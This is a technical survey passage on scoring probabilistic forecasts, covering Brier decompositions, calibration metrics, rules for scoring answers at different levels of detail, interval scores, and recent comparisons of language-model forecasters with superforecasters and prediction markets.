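Siegert tested the correction on simulated forecasts whose true resolution was 0.0292. Over 100 runs of 250 forecasts each, the standard estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average, and the corrected one was too low by 0.0003. But estimates from single runs typically differed from the average by about 0.008 with either method, so the correction removes a small bias but leaves a larger random error. Corrected terms can also fall below zero, which is impossible for the true values.

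### Letting the data choose the groups

Isotonic regression avoids choosing bins by assuming that claims with higher stated probabilities are at least as likely to be true. It puts the claims in order of stated probability, starting with each in its own group. Whenever a group has a higher share of true claims than the next group up, it merges the two. Here is the result for five claims:

| Stated probability | 10% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 90% |
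|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | false | true | false | true | true |
| Fitted frequency | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The method merged the 30% and 40% claims because the 30% claim was true and the 40% claim was false. The Brier score is 0.166 for the original labels, 0.10 for the fitted frequencies, and 0.24 for the base rate. Subtracting the fitted score from each of the other two, as in Siegert's three-score method, gives a miscalibration of 0.066 and a discrimination of 0.14. Dimitriadis and colleagues use these names for the isotonic versions of reliability and resolution. They showed that the terms always add up exactly, are never negative, and match Murphy's whenever the observed frequencies rise with the labels.

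For the rain forecasts in Niamey, this method separated discrimination from miscalibration, which the total score had combined. A leading European weather model scored 0.266, worse than the base rate's 0.244. Its forecasts contained some information about the rain, with discrimination of 0.044 compared with 0.032 for a forecast based on past climate, but their miscalibration of 0.066 more than cancelled that.

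The isotonic method assumes that frequencies rise with the labels, and it can mislead when they don't. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves that neither isotonic term can exceed the corresponding Murphy term, and notes that the method counts some miscalibration as a lack of resolution when the true frequencies go up and down. Yates's Analyst B, whose forecasts were inverted, is an extreme case. Isotonic regression merges B's two groups and gives a discrimination of zero, while Murphy's resolution is at its maximum. Zero is the more sensible answer for most purposes, because few users would think to reverse the forecasts.

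Isotonic regression doesn't remove the optimistic bias of small samples either. In the table above, it fitted frequencies of 0% and 100% to five claims. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) therefore uses the isotonic terms only as a description and bases its main comparison on the Brier score on new data. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) tried two versions of the isotonic split on insurance pricing models. One seemed to underestimate miscalibration and the other to overestimate it, though the true value was unknown. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) recommends fitting a straight line instead, especially when the forecasts are already close to calibrated, because a line is simpler and has less freedom to follow noise. Zero discrimination then means only that the forecasts and outcomes showed no linear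 relationship.

### Better calibration, worse predictions

Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, shows what can happen when researchers judge a method by calibration error alone. An earlier study by Gupta and Ramdas had compared ways of recalibrating image classifiers. Its winner was a form of histogram binning, which sorts the probabilities for each class into bins and replaces every probability in a bin with the frequency observed there. Resin took the same predictions, from seven neural networks, and split their Brier scores with isotonic regression. One of the two test sets was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives averages over the seven networks, with the Brier score and its terms multiplied by 100:

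| Method | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.063 | 8.282 | 0.781 | 95.1% |
| Histogram binning | 0.009 | 7.177 | 1.832 | 89.0% |
| Smoothed isotonic regression | 0.047 | 8.283 | 0.764 | 95.0% |

Histogram binning removed most of the miscalibration, but it worsened discrimination by about twenty times as much. The Brier score and the share of misclassified images both more than doubled. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. The networks had little miscalibration before binning, so even removing all of it could have improved the CIFAR-10 score by only 8%. Smoothed isotonic regression, which gives different forecasts different values and then makes the class probabilities add up to 1, removed less miscalibration but produced the best total score.

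The calibration result depends on how calibration is defined. The table checks each class separately. Resin also used a stricter definition, which tested whether the whole set of class probabilities matched the outcomes. Under that definition, histogram binning raised miscalibration from 0.059 to 0.604, because its probabilities no longer added up to 1. The Brier score was 1.832 either way. When two reasonable splits disagree, the total score is the safer basis for choosing a method.

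### Mixed topics can look like skill

Suppose a test contains 100 questions about whether a politician will hold a safe seat and 100 about whether a new company will reach its sales target. Ninety of the politicians and 10 of the companies succeed. A forecaster who knows only these two base rates gives every politician a 90% chance and every company a 10% chance.

| Questions | Resolution | AUROC | Brier score | Skill over the set's base rate |
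|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Companies | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Both together | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

The forecasts and their Brier score are the same in every row. Only the reference changes, because the combined set has a base rate of 50%. The forecaster looks excellent overall but cannot tell one politician from another or one company from another.

Weather forecasting has this problem too. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined two islands where the weather is random, so the best possible forecast is the local climate. When they pooled simulated forecasts from both islands, the standard calculations of Brier skill and AUROC showed skill, and showed more of it when the two climates differed more. They found a similar effect in 25 years of American winter rain forecasts. On a scale where random guesses get 0 and perfect forecasts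 get 1, the pooled score was about 0.415. It fell to about 0.28 when they grouped places with similar rainfall, scored each group separately and averaged the results.

Tests of language models often pool easy and hard question sets. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) describes a four-part test on which accuracy ranged from roughly 40% to over 80%. A method can get a high pooled AUROC on this test just by being more confident on the easier parts, and pooling can reverse the order of two methods. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) examined such reversals among 35 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, using 11,019 saved answers from four question sets. For one pair of methods, shifting about 13% of the weight within the mix made a reversal of 0.01 in AUROC possible. In the half of the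 data held out for confirmation, it took about 17%.

Evaluators can fix this by comparing forecasts within topics or by using a stronger reference. If the reference for each question is its own topic's base rate, the forecaster in the example has exactly zero skill. Siegert points out that the three-score method allows references other than the overall base rate. Hamill and Juras also suggest choosing events that are equally common everywhere, such as "warmer than the local median", and running base-rate forecasts through the scoring procedure to confirm that they score zero skill. However, splitting by topic leaves fewer questions in each topic, which brings back the errors of small samples.

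Knowing that parties hold safe seats more often than companies meet sales targets is still knowledge, and it would help a reader who didn't have it. The right reference therefore depends on what the reader already knows. A forecaster who gives every new company a 10% chance of success doesn't help an investor choose between them.

### How many forecasts does it take to beat a market?

A market price is a stronger reference than a topic's base rate because it differs from question to question. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a test in which AI agents forecast events on the betting site Polymarket before anyone knows the outcomes, so the answers cannot be in their training data. An agent's score is the market's Brier score minus its own, and an agent that copies the market gets zero. Both face the same questions, so the uncertainty terms cancel:

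score against the market = (agent's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's reliability term − agent's reliability term).

The first bracket is the resolution gain and the second is the reliability gap. Market prices are usually close to calibrated, so an agent has little to gain from better calibration and needs information that the market lacks.

Such an edge is hard to detect. If the market says 60% and the agent says 80%, the agent gains 0.12 if the event happens and loses 0.28 if it doesn't, so luck dominates any short series. For an event with true probability q, market price m and forecast p, the variance of the score is 4q(1 − q)(m − p)². Nechepurenko and Shuvalov used this to calculate how many resolved forecasts would give an 80% chance of detecting a real edge, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

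| True edge (Brier score) | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of forecasts needed. The figures assume that events are about 50% likely, that the agent differs from the market by 15 percentage points, and that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same election would count as fewer than ten independent ones. An agent with a smaller edge may also stay closer to the market, which reduces the variance. If the agent's probabilities are exactly right, its expected edge is (m − p)², so an edge of 0.01 corresponds to a difference of 10 points. With that difference, the number of forecasts needed falls from 1,392 to about 620.

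The paper has no results from real agents yet, only a simulation with about 350 forecasts per agent. Three simulated agents had better information than the market and beat it by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of these leads was statistically significant. One gained 0.0072 in resolution but lost 0.0028 through worse calibration. Another gained only 0.0006 in resolution and got most of its lead from better calibration.

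Even these small differences need care, because chance alone can produce resolution. An agent that chose its probabilities at random had a resolution of 0.0091. For ten bins and 350 forecasts, the formula for chance resolution gives an average of about 0.0064, nearly as much as the larger of the two resolution gains. Chance inflates the market's resolution as well, so part of the error cancels in the comparison, but 350 forecasts are too few to identify the source of a small edge.

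### What ECE, AUROC and resolution each miss

Studies of language models report the expected calibration error (ECE) more often than the reliability term. In the usual definition, given in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), forecasts are sorted into equal-width bins, and the ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of forecasts in each. The reliability term averages the squared gaps instead. The table gives the ECE for the four forecasters from the previous section and for a version of C that forecasts 20% when it should forecast 80%, and the reverse.

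| Forecaster | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B: 90% or 10% at random | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C: informed and calibrated | 0 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| D: informed and overconfident | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| C reversed | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

ECE cannot distinguish C from A, which has no information. AUROC does not detect D's overconfidence, and resolution detects neither that nor the reversal. The Brier score can show whether D's information outweighs its overconfidence. Reporting ECE and AUROC together would separate all five but could not show this, because the two don't combine into a score.

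Resolution also depends on the base rate. Its maximum is 0.25 when half the claims are true and 0.0475 when 5% are, so a lower score on another question set may only mean that a smaller share of its claims were true. AUROC runs from 0 to 1 at any base rate. Mixing topics can make ECE, AUROC and resolution all misleading, since the forecaster who knew only the two base rates had an ECE of zero and a high AUROC and resolution.

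### Unequal weights and daily updates

Forecasting tournaments often let people revise their forecasts until a question closes. If every daily forecast counts equally, a question open for 100 days has ten times the influence of one open for ten. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) adapts both Murphy's and Yates's formulas to this case. Each daily forecast gets a weight of 1/(number of questions × number of days its question was open). In Murphy's formula, each group's total weight replaces n_k/N, and the observed frequencies become weighted averages.

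They applied the method to four forecasting systems in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The system with the worst overall score, 0.353 on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, had the best discrimination and the worst calibration. Recalibration might have moved it up the ranking. Each system made 8,968 daily forecasts, but there were only 76 questions and therefore 76 outcomes to learn from.

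The questions ranged from elections to disease counts, and "option A" meant something different in each, so Merkle and Hartman shuffled the order of the options many times and averaged the results. For yes-or-no questions, shuffling pushes the base rate towards 50%, which they acknowledge is artificial. A 50% base rate is also a weak reference. Someone who says 90% for every safe seat has no resolution, but shuffling turns half of those forecasts into a 10% chance of losing the seat, which raises the resolution to 0.16. When questions share the same options, their method lets evaluators keep the original base rate, which avoids the problem.

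The weighted formulas also require every forecaster to answer the same questions at the same times. When language models decline different questions, an evaluator has to fill in the missing forecasts or use a statistical model that accounts for them.

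## How should claims with different amounts of detail be scored?

Murphy's split takes a list of claims as given, so it doesn't measure how much those claims rule out. This hardly matters in a forecasting tournament, because the question fixes the level of detail. Everyone who answers "Will the bill pass by 30 June?" is forecasting the same event. But a language model asked when somebody was born can answer with a day, a year or a century, so its answer determines which claim the evaluator scores. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when forecasters face exactly the same situations, and two models that answer at different levels of detail are in effect answering different questions.

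### Accuracy rewards vagueness and exact matching rewards detail

Yona and colleagues give the example of a question about where the Guildhall School of Music and Drama has its headquarters. "The Barbican Centre" and "London" are both correct. If the list of accepted answers contains only the Barbican Centre, "London" is marked wrong, so a model that knows only the city does best to guess a building. If the list contains both, the two answers score the same, so a model that is unsure of the building does best to name the city.

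Making claims vaguer can greatly increase their accuracy. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) asked a small model for the birth and death dates of prominent people, and 14% of its answers were correct. When they reduced those dates to the century, 87% were correct, even though the model had gained no information.

Even if a model has to give probabilities, it can score well by picking claims it is certain about. If it honestly gives a claim probability p, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), where lower is better. This is zero whether the model is certain the claim is true or certain it is false, so giving 0% to "Mark Bils was born in 1700" gets a perfect score.

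### A Brier score for free-form answers

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, adapted the Brier score to questions that come without a list of options, such as which company the US government will buy a stake in. The model gives one answer and a probability q that it is right. Higher scores are better:

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right
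- −q² if the answer is wrong

The rule comes from the multiple-option Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over every possible answer. Chandak and colleagues assume that the model gives zero probability to everything except its guess. If the guess is right, the only error is 1 − q, so the penalty is (1 − q)². If it is wrong, the errors are q on the guess and 1 on the true answer, so the penalty is 1 + q². Subtracting the penalty from 1 gives the rule.

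One of their questions was which country would face a new 25% American tariff by 30 July 2025. A model answered South Korea with 85% confidence. The correct answer was India, so the model scored −0.72. The same wrong answer at 30% would have scored −0.09, and a right answer at 60% would have scored 0.84.

If the answer's true probability is p, the expected score is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

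The expected score is highest when q equals p, where it is p². Exaggeration lowers the expected score by (q − p)², as it does under the ordinary Brier score. Since p² rises with p, the model also scores best by giving its most probable answer, so it no longer gains from giving an answer that is certain to be false.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains models with the same rule, written as one point for a correct answer minus the ordinary Brier penalty. It proves that the rule still rewards both accuracy and calibration if any other bounded proper score replaces the Brier penalty. The bound matters because under an unbounded penalty, such as the log score, a deliberately wrong answer can score better than a best guess. With natural logarithms, a model whose best guess has a 20% chance of being right, and which reports that chance accurately, expects 0.2 points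 for correctness and a log penalty of 0.5, a net loss of 0.3. If it instead gave an answer certain to be wrong and labelled it 0%, it would score zero.

Asking for a single guess discards the probabilities the model would give to other answers, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that assuming zero for all of them is technically incorrect. Suppose one forecaster gives 40% to a candidate and 30% to each of two rivals, while another gives 40% to the same candidate and 1% to each of sixty others. If both are calibrated, the first has narrowed the possibilities much further, but both have an expected score of 0.16. Scoring every option would give the first an expected score of 0.34 and the second 0.17.

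The rule rewards honest confidence, but like plain accuracy, it favours the vaguer answer whenever the grader would accept both a specific answer and a vaguer one. A day is never more probable than the year that contains it, so the expected score, p², is never lower for the year. Someone who is 40% sure of a day, 80% sure of the year and 95% sure of the decade expects 0.16, 0.64 and 0.90 for the three answers, and could get a perfect 1 by saying "in the last thousand years".

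Chandak and colleagues avoid this by stating the accepted answer format in each question, so in effect the questioner again fixes the level of detail. When they asked who would become prime minister of Ukraine, the answer had to be the full name as parliament announced it. They also removed questions with numerical answers.

### Content as prior improbability

Rewarding detail requires a way to measure it. *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) defines the content of a sentence by the possibilities it excludes. In its example, a census of three people records only whether each is male or female and young or old, which allows 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 results. "The first person is female" excludes 32 of them. "The first is a young man and the second a young woman" excludes 60, leaving only the four possibilities for the third person.

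Their simplest measure of content is 1 minus the prior probability, which is the sentence's probability before anyone looks at the evidence. If all 64 results are equally likely, the two sentences have contents of 0.5 and 0.94. By the extension rule, a sentence that implies another can't be more probable, so it has at least as much content.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's other measure, the logarithm of 1 divided by the prior probability, gives the same sentences 1 bit and 4 bits. The logarithm works better for dates. Suppose a person is equally likely to have been born on any day in a 1,000-year period. The simple measure gives 0.99 for naming the decade, 0.999 for the year and 0.999997 for the day, so the three answers look almost equally informative. The logarithmic measure gives 6.6, 10.0 and 18.5 bits.

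A false sentence can have high content. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted that a contradiction has the most content because it excludes every possibility, and remarked that "it is too informative to be true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes the philosopher Luciano Floridi's reply that only true statements should count as information. An evaluator can use content to set the score for correct claims, and a separate rule for incorrect ones, without settling that dispute.

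### Paying for detail and charging for errors

Ellinger and Groh's scoring rule works this way. It starts from the range of possibilities before the answer, which for dates they set at 1,000 years, and compares it with the range that the answer leaves open:

gain = log(starting range / remaining range) / log(starting range / finest range).

The finest range is one day, so naming the day has a gain of 1 and naming only the millennium has a gain of 0. For a year, the gain is log(1,000)/log(365,000) = 0.539, and for a decade it is 0.360. A correct answer earns its gain, a wrong answer earns −1, and no answer earns 0. The expected utility of an answer with probability p is therefore

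p × gain − (1 − p).

The table shows the expected scores under this rule and three others for the person who is 40% sure of the day, 80% sure of the year and 95% sure of the decade.

| Answer | Gain | Accuracy, any correct level accepted | Exact match with the full date | Gain, errors score 0 | Gain, errors score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | 0.40 | **0.40** | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Year | 0.539 | 0.80 | 0 | **0.43** | 0.23 |
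| Decade | 0.360 | **0.95** | 0 | 0.34 | **0.29** |

The person's knowledge doesn't change, but the best answer is the day under exact matching, the year when errors have no penalty, and the decade when the penalty is 1. With the penalty, guessing the day is worse than saying "I don't know". But the rule doesn't always favour vagueness. Naming the century would score at most 0.18, even if the person were certain. When Ellinger and Groh reduced the small model's dates to centuries, its average utility rose from −0.74 to only 0.03, despite the 87% accuracy.

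Choosing the size of the penalty means judging how much harm a wrong answer does. In this example, the year is the best answer for any penalty below about 0.6. Above that, the decade is best until the penalty is large enough to favour an even vaguer answer. With a penalty of 1, an answer is worth giving only if its probability is above 1/(1 + gain), which is 50% for a day, 65% for a year and 74% for a decade. Vaguer answers need more certainty because they score less when they are right. The penalty also affects whether Ellinger and Groh's own training method appears to help. On questions about places, training lowered the scores of all four models when errors scored 0, but raised the scores of three when errors scored −1.

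The gain also depends on the starting range. Someone asking about a living person already knows the birth was within roughly the last hundred years. Using 100 years instead of 1,000 lowers the gain for a year to 0.438 and for a decade to 0.219. If errors carry no penalty, the day then becomes the best answer, scoring 0.40 against 0.35 for the year.

In earlier work, Yona and colleagues gave full marks for the most detailed correct answer and multiplied the marks by a constant factor below one for each coarser level. The evaluator has to choose that factor. The person in the example should give the year if the factor is 0.61 and the day if it is 0.37. Ellinger and Groh's gain uses measured durations instead, which is an improvement for dates, but someone still has to choose the starting range and the penalty.

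Their utility also leaves out any probability that the model states. Multiplying the free-form Brier score by the gain would include it. Stating q = p would still maximize the expected score, which would then be gain × p², or 0.16 for the day, 0.34 for the year and 0.32 for the decade. The year scores only slightly higher than the decade, and a different starting range could reverse their order.

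### Scoring a whole distribution

A forecaster can avoid choosing between the day, the year and the decade by spreading probability over every possible day. The person in the example would put 40% on one day, another 40% on the rest of that year, 15% on the rest of the decade and 5% on the rest of the thousand years. A proper score then compares this distribution with the true date.

Under the log score, a forecast's gain over a reference that treats all 365,000 days as equally likely is the logarithm of 365,000 times the probability the forecast gave to the true day. The table gives the expected gain for four forecasts, assuming the probabilities of 40%, 80% and 95% are correct. The forecasts spread their probability evenly within each range.

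| Forecast | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| 95% on the decade | 6.0 |
| 80% on the year, 95% on the decade | 8.1 |
| 40% on the day, 80% on the year, 95% on the decade | 10.7 |
| 95% on the day, 5% on all other days | 4.8 |

Each extra piece of knowledge raises the expected score, by 2.1 bits for the year and another 2.6 for the day. So a detail the person is only 40% sure of is worth including, as long as it comes with the right probability. The last forecast, an example of confident specificity, names the same day as the one above it but scores worse than a forecast that names only the decade.

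The log score also connects probability with content. A forecaster who is certain of the day gains 18.5 bits if right, which equals the content of the claim. If wrong, the forecaster gets an infinite penalty, so this rule doesn't need a separate penalty for errors.

Subtracting the reference's score, as in the table, keeps the rule proper. The usual skill formula also divides by the largest possible improvement, and Gneiting and Raftery note that this generally makes the result improper. For the Brier score, the advantage of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

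The log score does not depend on how far a forecast is from the truth. A forecast that puts 95% on the day before the true date scores the same as one that puts 95% on a day three centuries earlier, if both spread the remaining 5% evenly. For numbers and dates, Gneiting and Raftery describe the continuous ranked probability score, which does depend on distance. It is the total of the Brier scores for the yes-or-no forecasts "the true value is at or below this threshold", taken over every possible threshold. If the forecast is a single value, the penalty is its distance from the truth.

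In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a caterer is preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "201 people will attend" is false and "between 100 and 200 people will attend" is true, but the false statement is more informative. Any score that marks claims only as right or wrong would rank the true one higher. The continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better, gives the false statement a penalty of 1 guest. The true one gets about 33, if we take it to mean that every number in the range is equally likely.

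### Interval scores

People rarely state a full distribution, but they can often give a range. The interval score asks for a lower end L and an upper end U that should contain the true value with a fixed probability, such as 80%. Gneiting and Raftery trace it back at least to Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. With α for the permitted chance of a miss, here 0.2, the penalty is

(U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from the true value to the interval, or 0 if it lies inside).

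An 80% interval receives a penalty of 1 point for each unit of width, plus 10 points for each unit by which it misses the true value. Raising the upper end by one unit adds 1 point for width but removes 10 points if the true value lies above the new end. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of a higher value is above 10%. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so the best interval leaves a 10% chance that the true value falls on each side.

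Suppose the caterer's uncertainty about the number of guests follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10:

| Interval | Chance of containing the number | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess ± 5 | 38% | 50 |
| Best guess ± 12.8 | 80% | 35 |
| Best guess ± 30 | 99.7% | 60 |

The score penalizes both false precision and excessive caution, which *FinBench* (2026), a test of financial forecasting, calls "recklessness" and "cowardice". Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, can't do this by itself. *QuantSightBench* (2026), which tests language models' numerical forecasts, points out that a model could get perfect coverage by always answering "between minus infinity and infinity".

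Even coverage and average width together can mislead. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a process whose next value was sometimes easy to predict and sometimes hard, and compared three ways of making 95% intervals over 100,000 forecasts:

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the true distribution of the next value | 95.0% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Gives the same interval every time | 95.1% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
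| Minimizes average width for 95% coverage | 95.0% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The third method achieved the right coverage and the narrowest intervals by shrinking the interval to a single point when the next value was hardest to predict. An evaluator who looked only at coverage and width would have chosen it. The interval score correctly ranked the true distribution first because it also penalizes misses by their distance from the interval.

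An interval's width is measured in the same units as the quantity being estimated, so questions about large quantities can dominate an average score. Yet an error of a million people is far less serious for a country's population than for a town's. *QuantSightBench* and *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), a study of language models' numerical estimates, therefore take logarithms of the interval and the true value before scoring. A range of 10 to 20 then receives the same width penalty as a range of 1 million to 2 million. The score remains proper because taking logarithms preserves the order of the values. But the method works only for positive quantities, so it can't be used for investment returns or anything else that can fall below zero. It also scores relative rather than absolute errors, which may not suit a caterer who pays for each meal.

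The interval score handles the trade-off by fixing the probability and letting the detail vary. Chandak and colleagues' questions do the reverse. Both methods leave some knowledge unscored. In the birth-date example, the 80% interval is the whole year if the remaining 20% is split equally between earlier and later dates, so the person's 40% belief in a single day would not affect the score.

### What prose leaves out

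All these scores require information that ordinary prose often doesn't supply:

| Score | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Free-form Brier score | A stated probability and a fixed level of detail |
| Gain with a penalty | A hierarchy of answers, a starting range and a price for errors |
| Score for a full distribution | A set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a reference distribution to measure skill |
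| Interval score | A numerical quantity and an agreed confidence level |

These scoring methods also all need a question that somebody can resolve. Dates form a hierarchy, because every day belongs to one month and every month to one year. Places mostly do too, although Ellinger and Groh had to estimate the gains from the 1,092 cities in their data, and they gave every country the same gain regardless of how many of those cities it contained. Most other answers are harder to arrange in a hierarchy. A model asked who wrote *The Golden Gate* could answer "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" or "a novelist", each vaguer than the last. But "a Scottish novelist" and "a writer of thrillers" can't be put in order, because neither implies the other.

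People often disagree about which of two answers is more detailed. When Ellinger and Groh asked two annotators to compare 200 pairs of answers, the annotators agreed on only 68%. After discussion, they classed 21 pairs as not comparable. *Granuscore* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, proposes an automatic measure of detail that needs no hierarchy. On the pairs the annotators could put in order, the measure's agreement with them was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting words did better, at 0.38, and combining the two gave 0.48. None of these is accurate enough to set the reward for an individual answer, though they may be good enough to compare averages over thousands of answers.

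Checking prose introduces errors. Ellinger and Groh's program had to find the place named in each answer and match it to a database, and it did both correctly for 21 of the 25 answers checked. Correcting the mistakes they found changed whether one model had higher utility on places before or after training. Their method also can't score "either Paris or Lyon", which rules out almost everything else but doesn't fit one level of the hierarchy. And it marks an answer wrong if it is more detailed than the database, even if the extra detail is true.

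The reference distribution is harder still to define for prose. Carnap and Bar-Hillel could count possibilities because they used a tiny artificial language, but English sentences can describe infinitely many. They also defined how much content a sentence adds to what someone already knows. It adds none if that knowledge already implies the sentence. For a reader who knows where Paris is, "Paris, France" has no more content than "Paris", so an evaluator who rewarded each detail separately would give credit for the same information twice.

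Writing resolvable questions is difficult even when that is the goal. Chandak and colleagues had a language model write about 745,000 forecasting questions and answers from news articles. A second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article didn't clearly establish the answer. A sentence such as "tensions are likely to remain high" would fail the same check because it includes no event or date that could show it to be false.

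## How good are language models at forecasting events?

Organisers of forecasting tests avoid much of this trouble by writing each question themselves, with a date and a rule for settling it, so the model only has to supply a probability. On such tests in late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as teams of expert human forecasters. Nobody has yet shown that these systems are more accurate than the experts or reliably better than betting markets. They search the news and often combine several language models. A language model that answers from memory does only slightly better than someone who repeats the base rate.

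### Against expert forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test on events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Half of its questions come from betting markets and forecasting sites, and the other half, called dataset questions, are about regularly published data series such as share prices and economic statistics.

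The leaderboard uses the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

Higher scores on the index are better. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and someone who always says 50% gets 50. A forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side every time but gets only 51, so the index isn't the percentage of right answers. The score that represents zero skill also depends on how often the events happen. If 30% of them happen, someone who repeats that base rate every time gets 54.

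Kučinskas and colleagues call the index strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A commenter doubted this, with good reason. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. The incentive to exaggerate fades over hundreds of questions, so it matters little for a leaderboard, but it would matter if someone paid forecasters by their index on each question.

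AI systems caught up faster than the institute's trend line suggested. In October 2025, its *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. When the leaderboard switched to the Brier Index in March 2026, the superforecasters scored 70.6 and the two best AI systems scored 67.9. Kučinskas and colleagues extended the trend and expected parity in May 2027, with a 95% range from April 2026 to May 2028.

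By July, the institute could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several systems from that of the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent articles, collects forecasts from several models and has another model turn their reasoning into a final probability. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. These results do not establish that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters.

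The institute thinks AI systems have an advantage on dataset questions, which mostly require looking up data and working out base rates. Market questions more often need judgement about one-off events. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reports in *The Copier Line* that Cassi's system led the superforecasters by 76.6 to 75.6 on market questions alone on 11 August.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has a commercial interest in this objection, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The comparison also rests on few human forecasts, since only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved.

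The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by recruiting ten professional forecasters for each tournament. They answer some of the same questions as the AI systems, or bots, which cannot see their forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions does not affect the choice. It then compares the two teams' combined forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero is a tie:

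| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the last two tournaments was too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten individually beat every bot in the summer. The result depends on which bots are in the team, because a team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reports that bots held first, fourth and fifth place in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, on 20 August.

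### Forecasting from memory

All these scores combine calibration with resolution. Li, Li and Cong (2026) separate the two for one model in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*. They drew 3,000 yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket, covering nine subject areas. Six models gave probabilities from the question alone, with no market price, background or search. The table covers markets that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, which Li and colleagues treat as too late to be in the models' training data.

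| Model | Brier score | Base-rate score | Skill over base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 | −0.08 |

The Claude models beat the base rate by a small but statistically significant margin. The larger Qwen model did not, and the smaller one was significantly worse than the base rate. Newer Claude versions did no better than older ones. On the same questions, Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1, and the two Sonnet versions' scores were indistinguishable.

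Li and colleagues give Murphy's terms for Opus without naming the version, though the later score fits Opus 4.6 better than 4.1:

| Term | Markets resolved by the end of 2024 | Markets resolved from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.193 |

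Opus had a better Brier score on the later events but slightly less skill. Its margin over the base rate (resolution minus reliability) fell from 0.025 to 0.022. The Brier score improved only because the later outcomes were less evenly split between yes and no, which lowered the uncertainty term.

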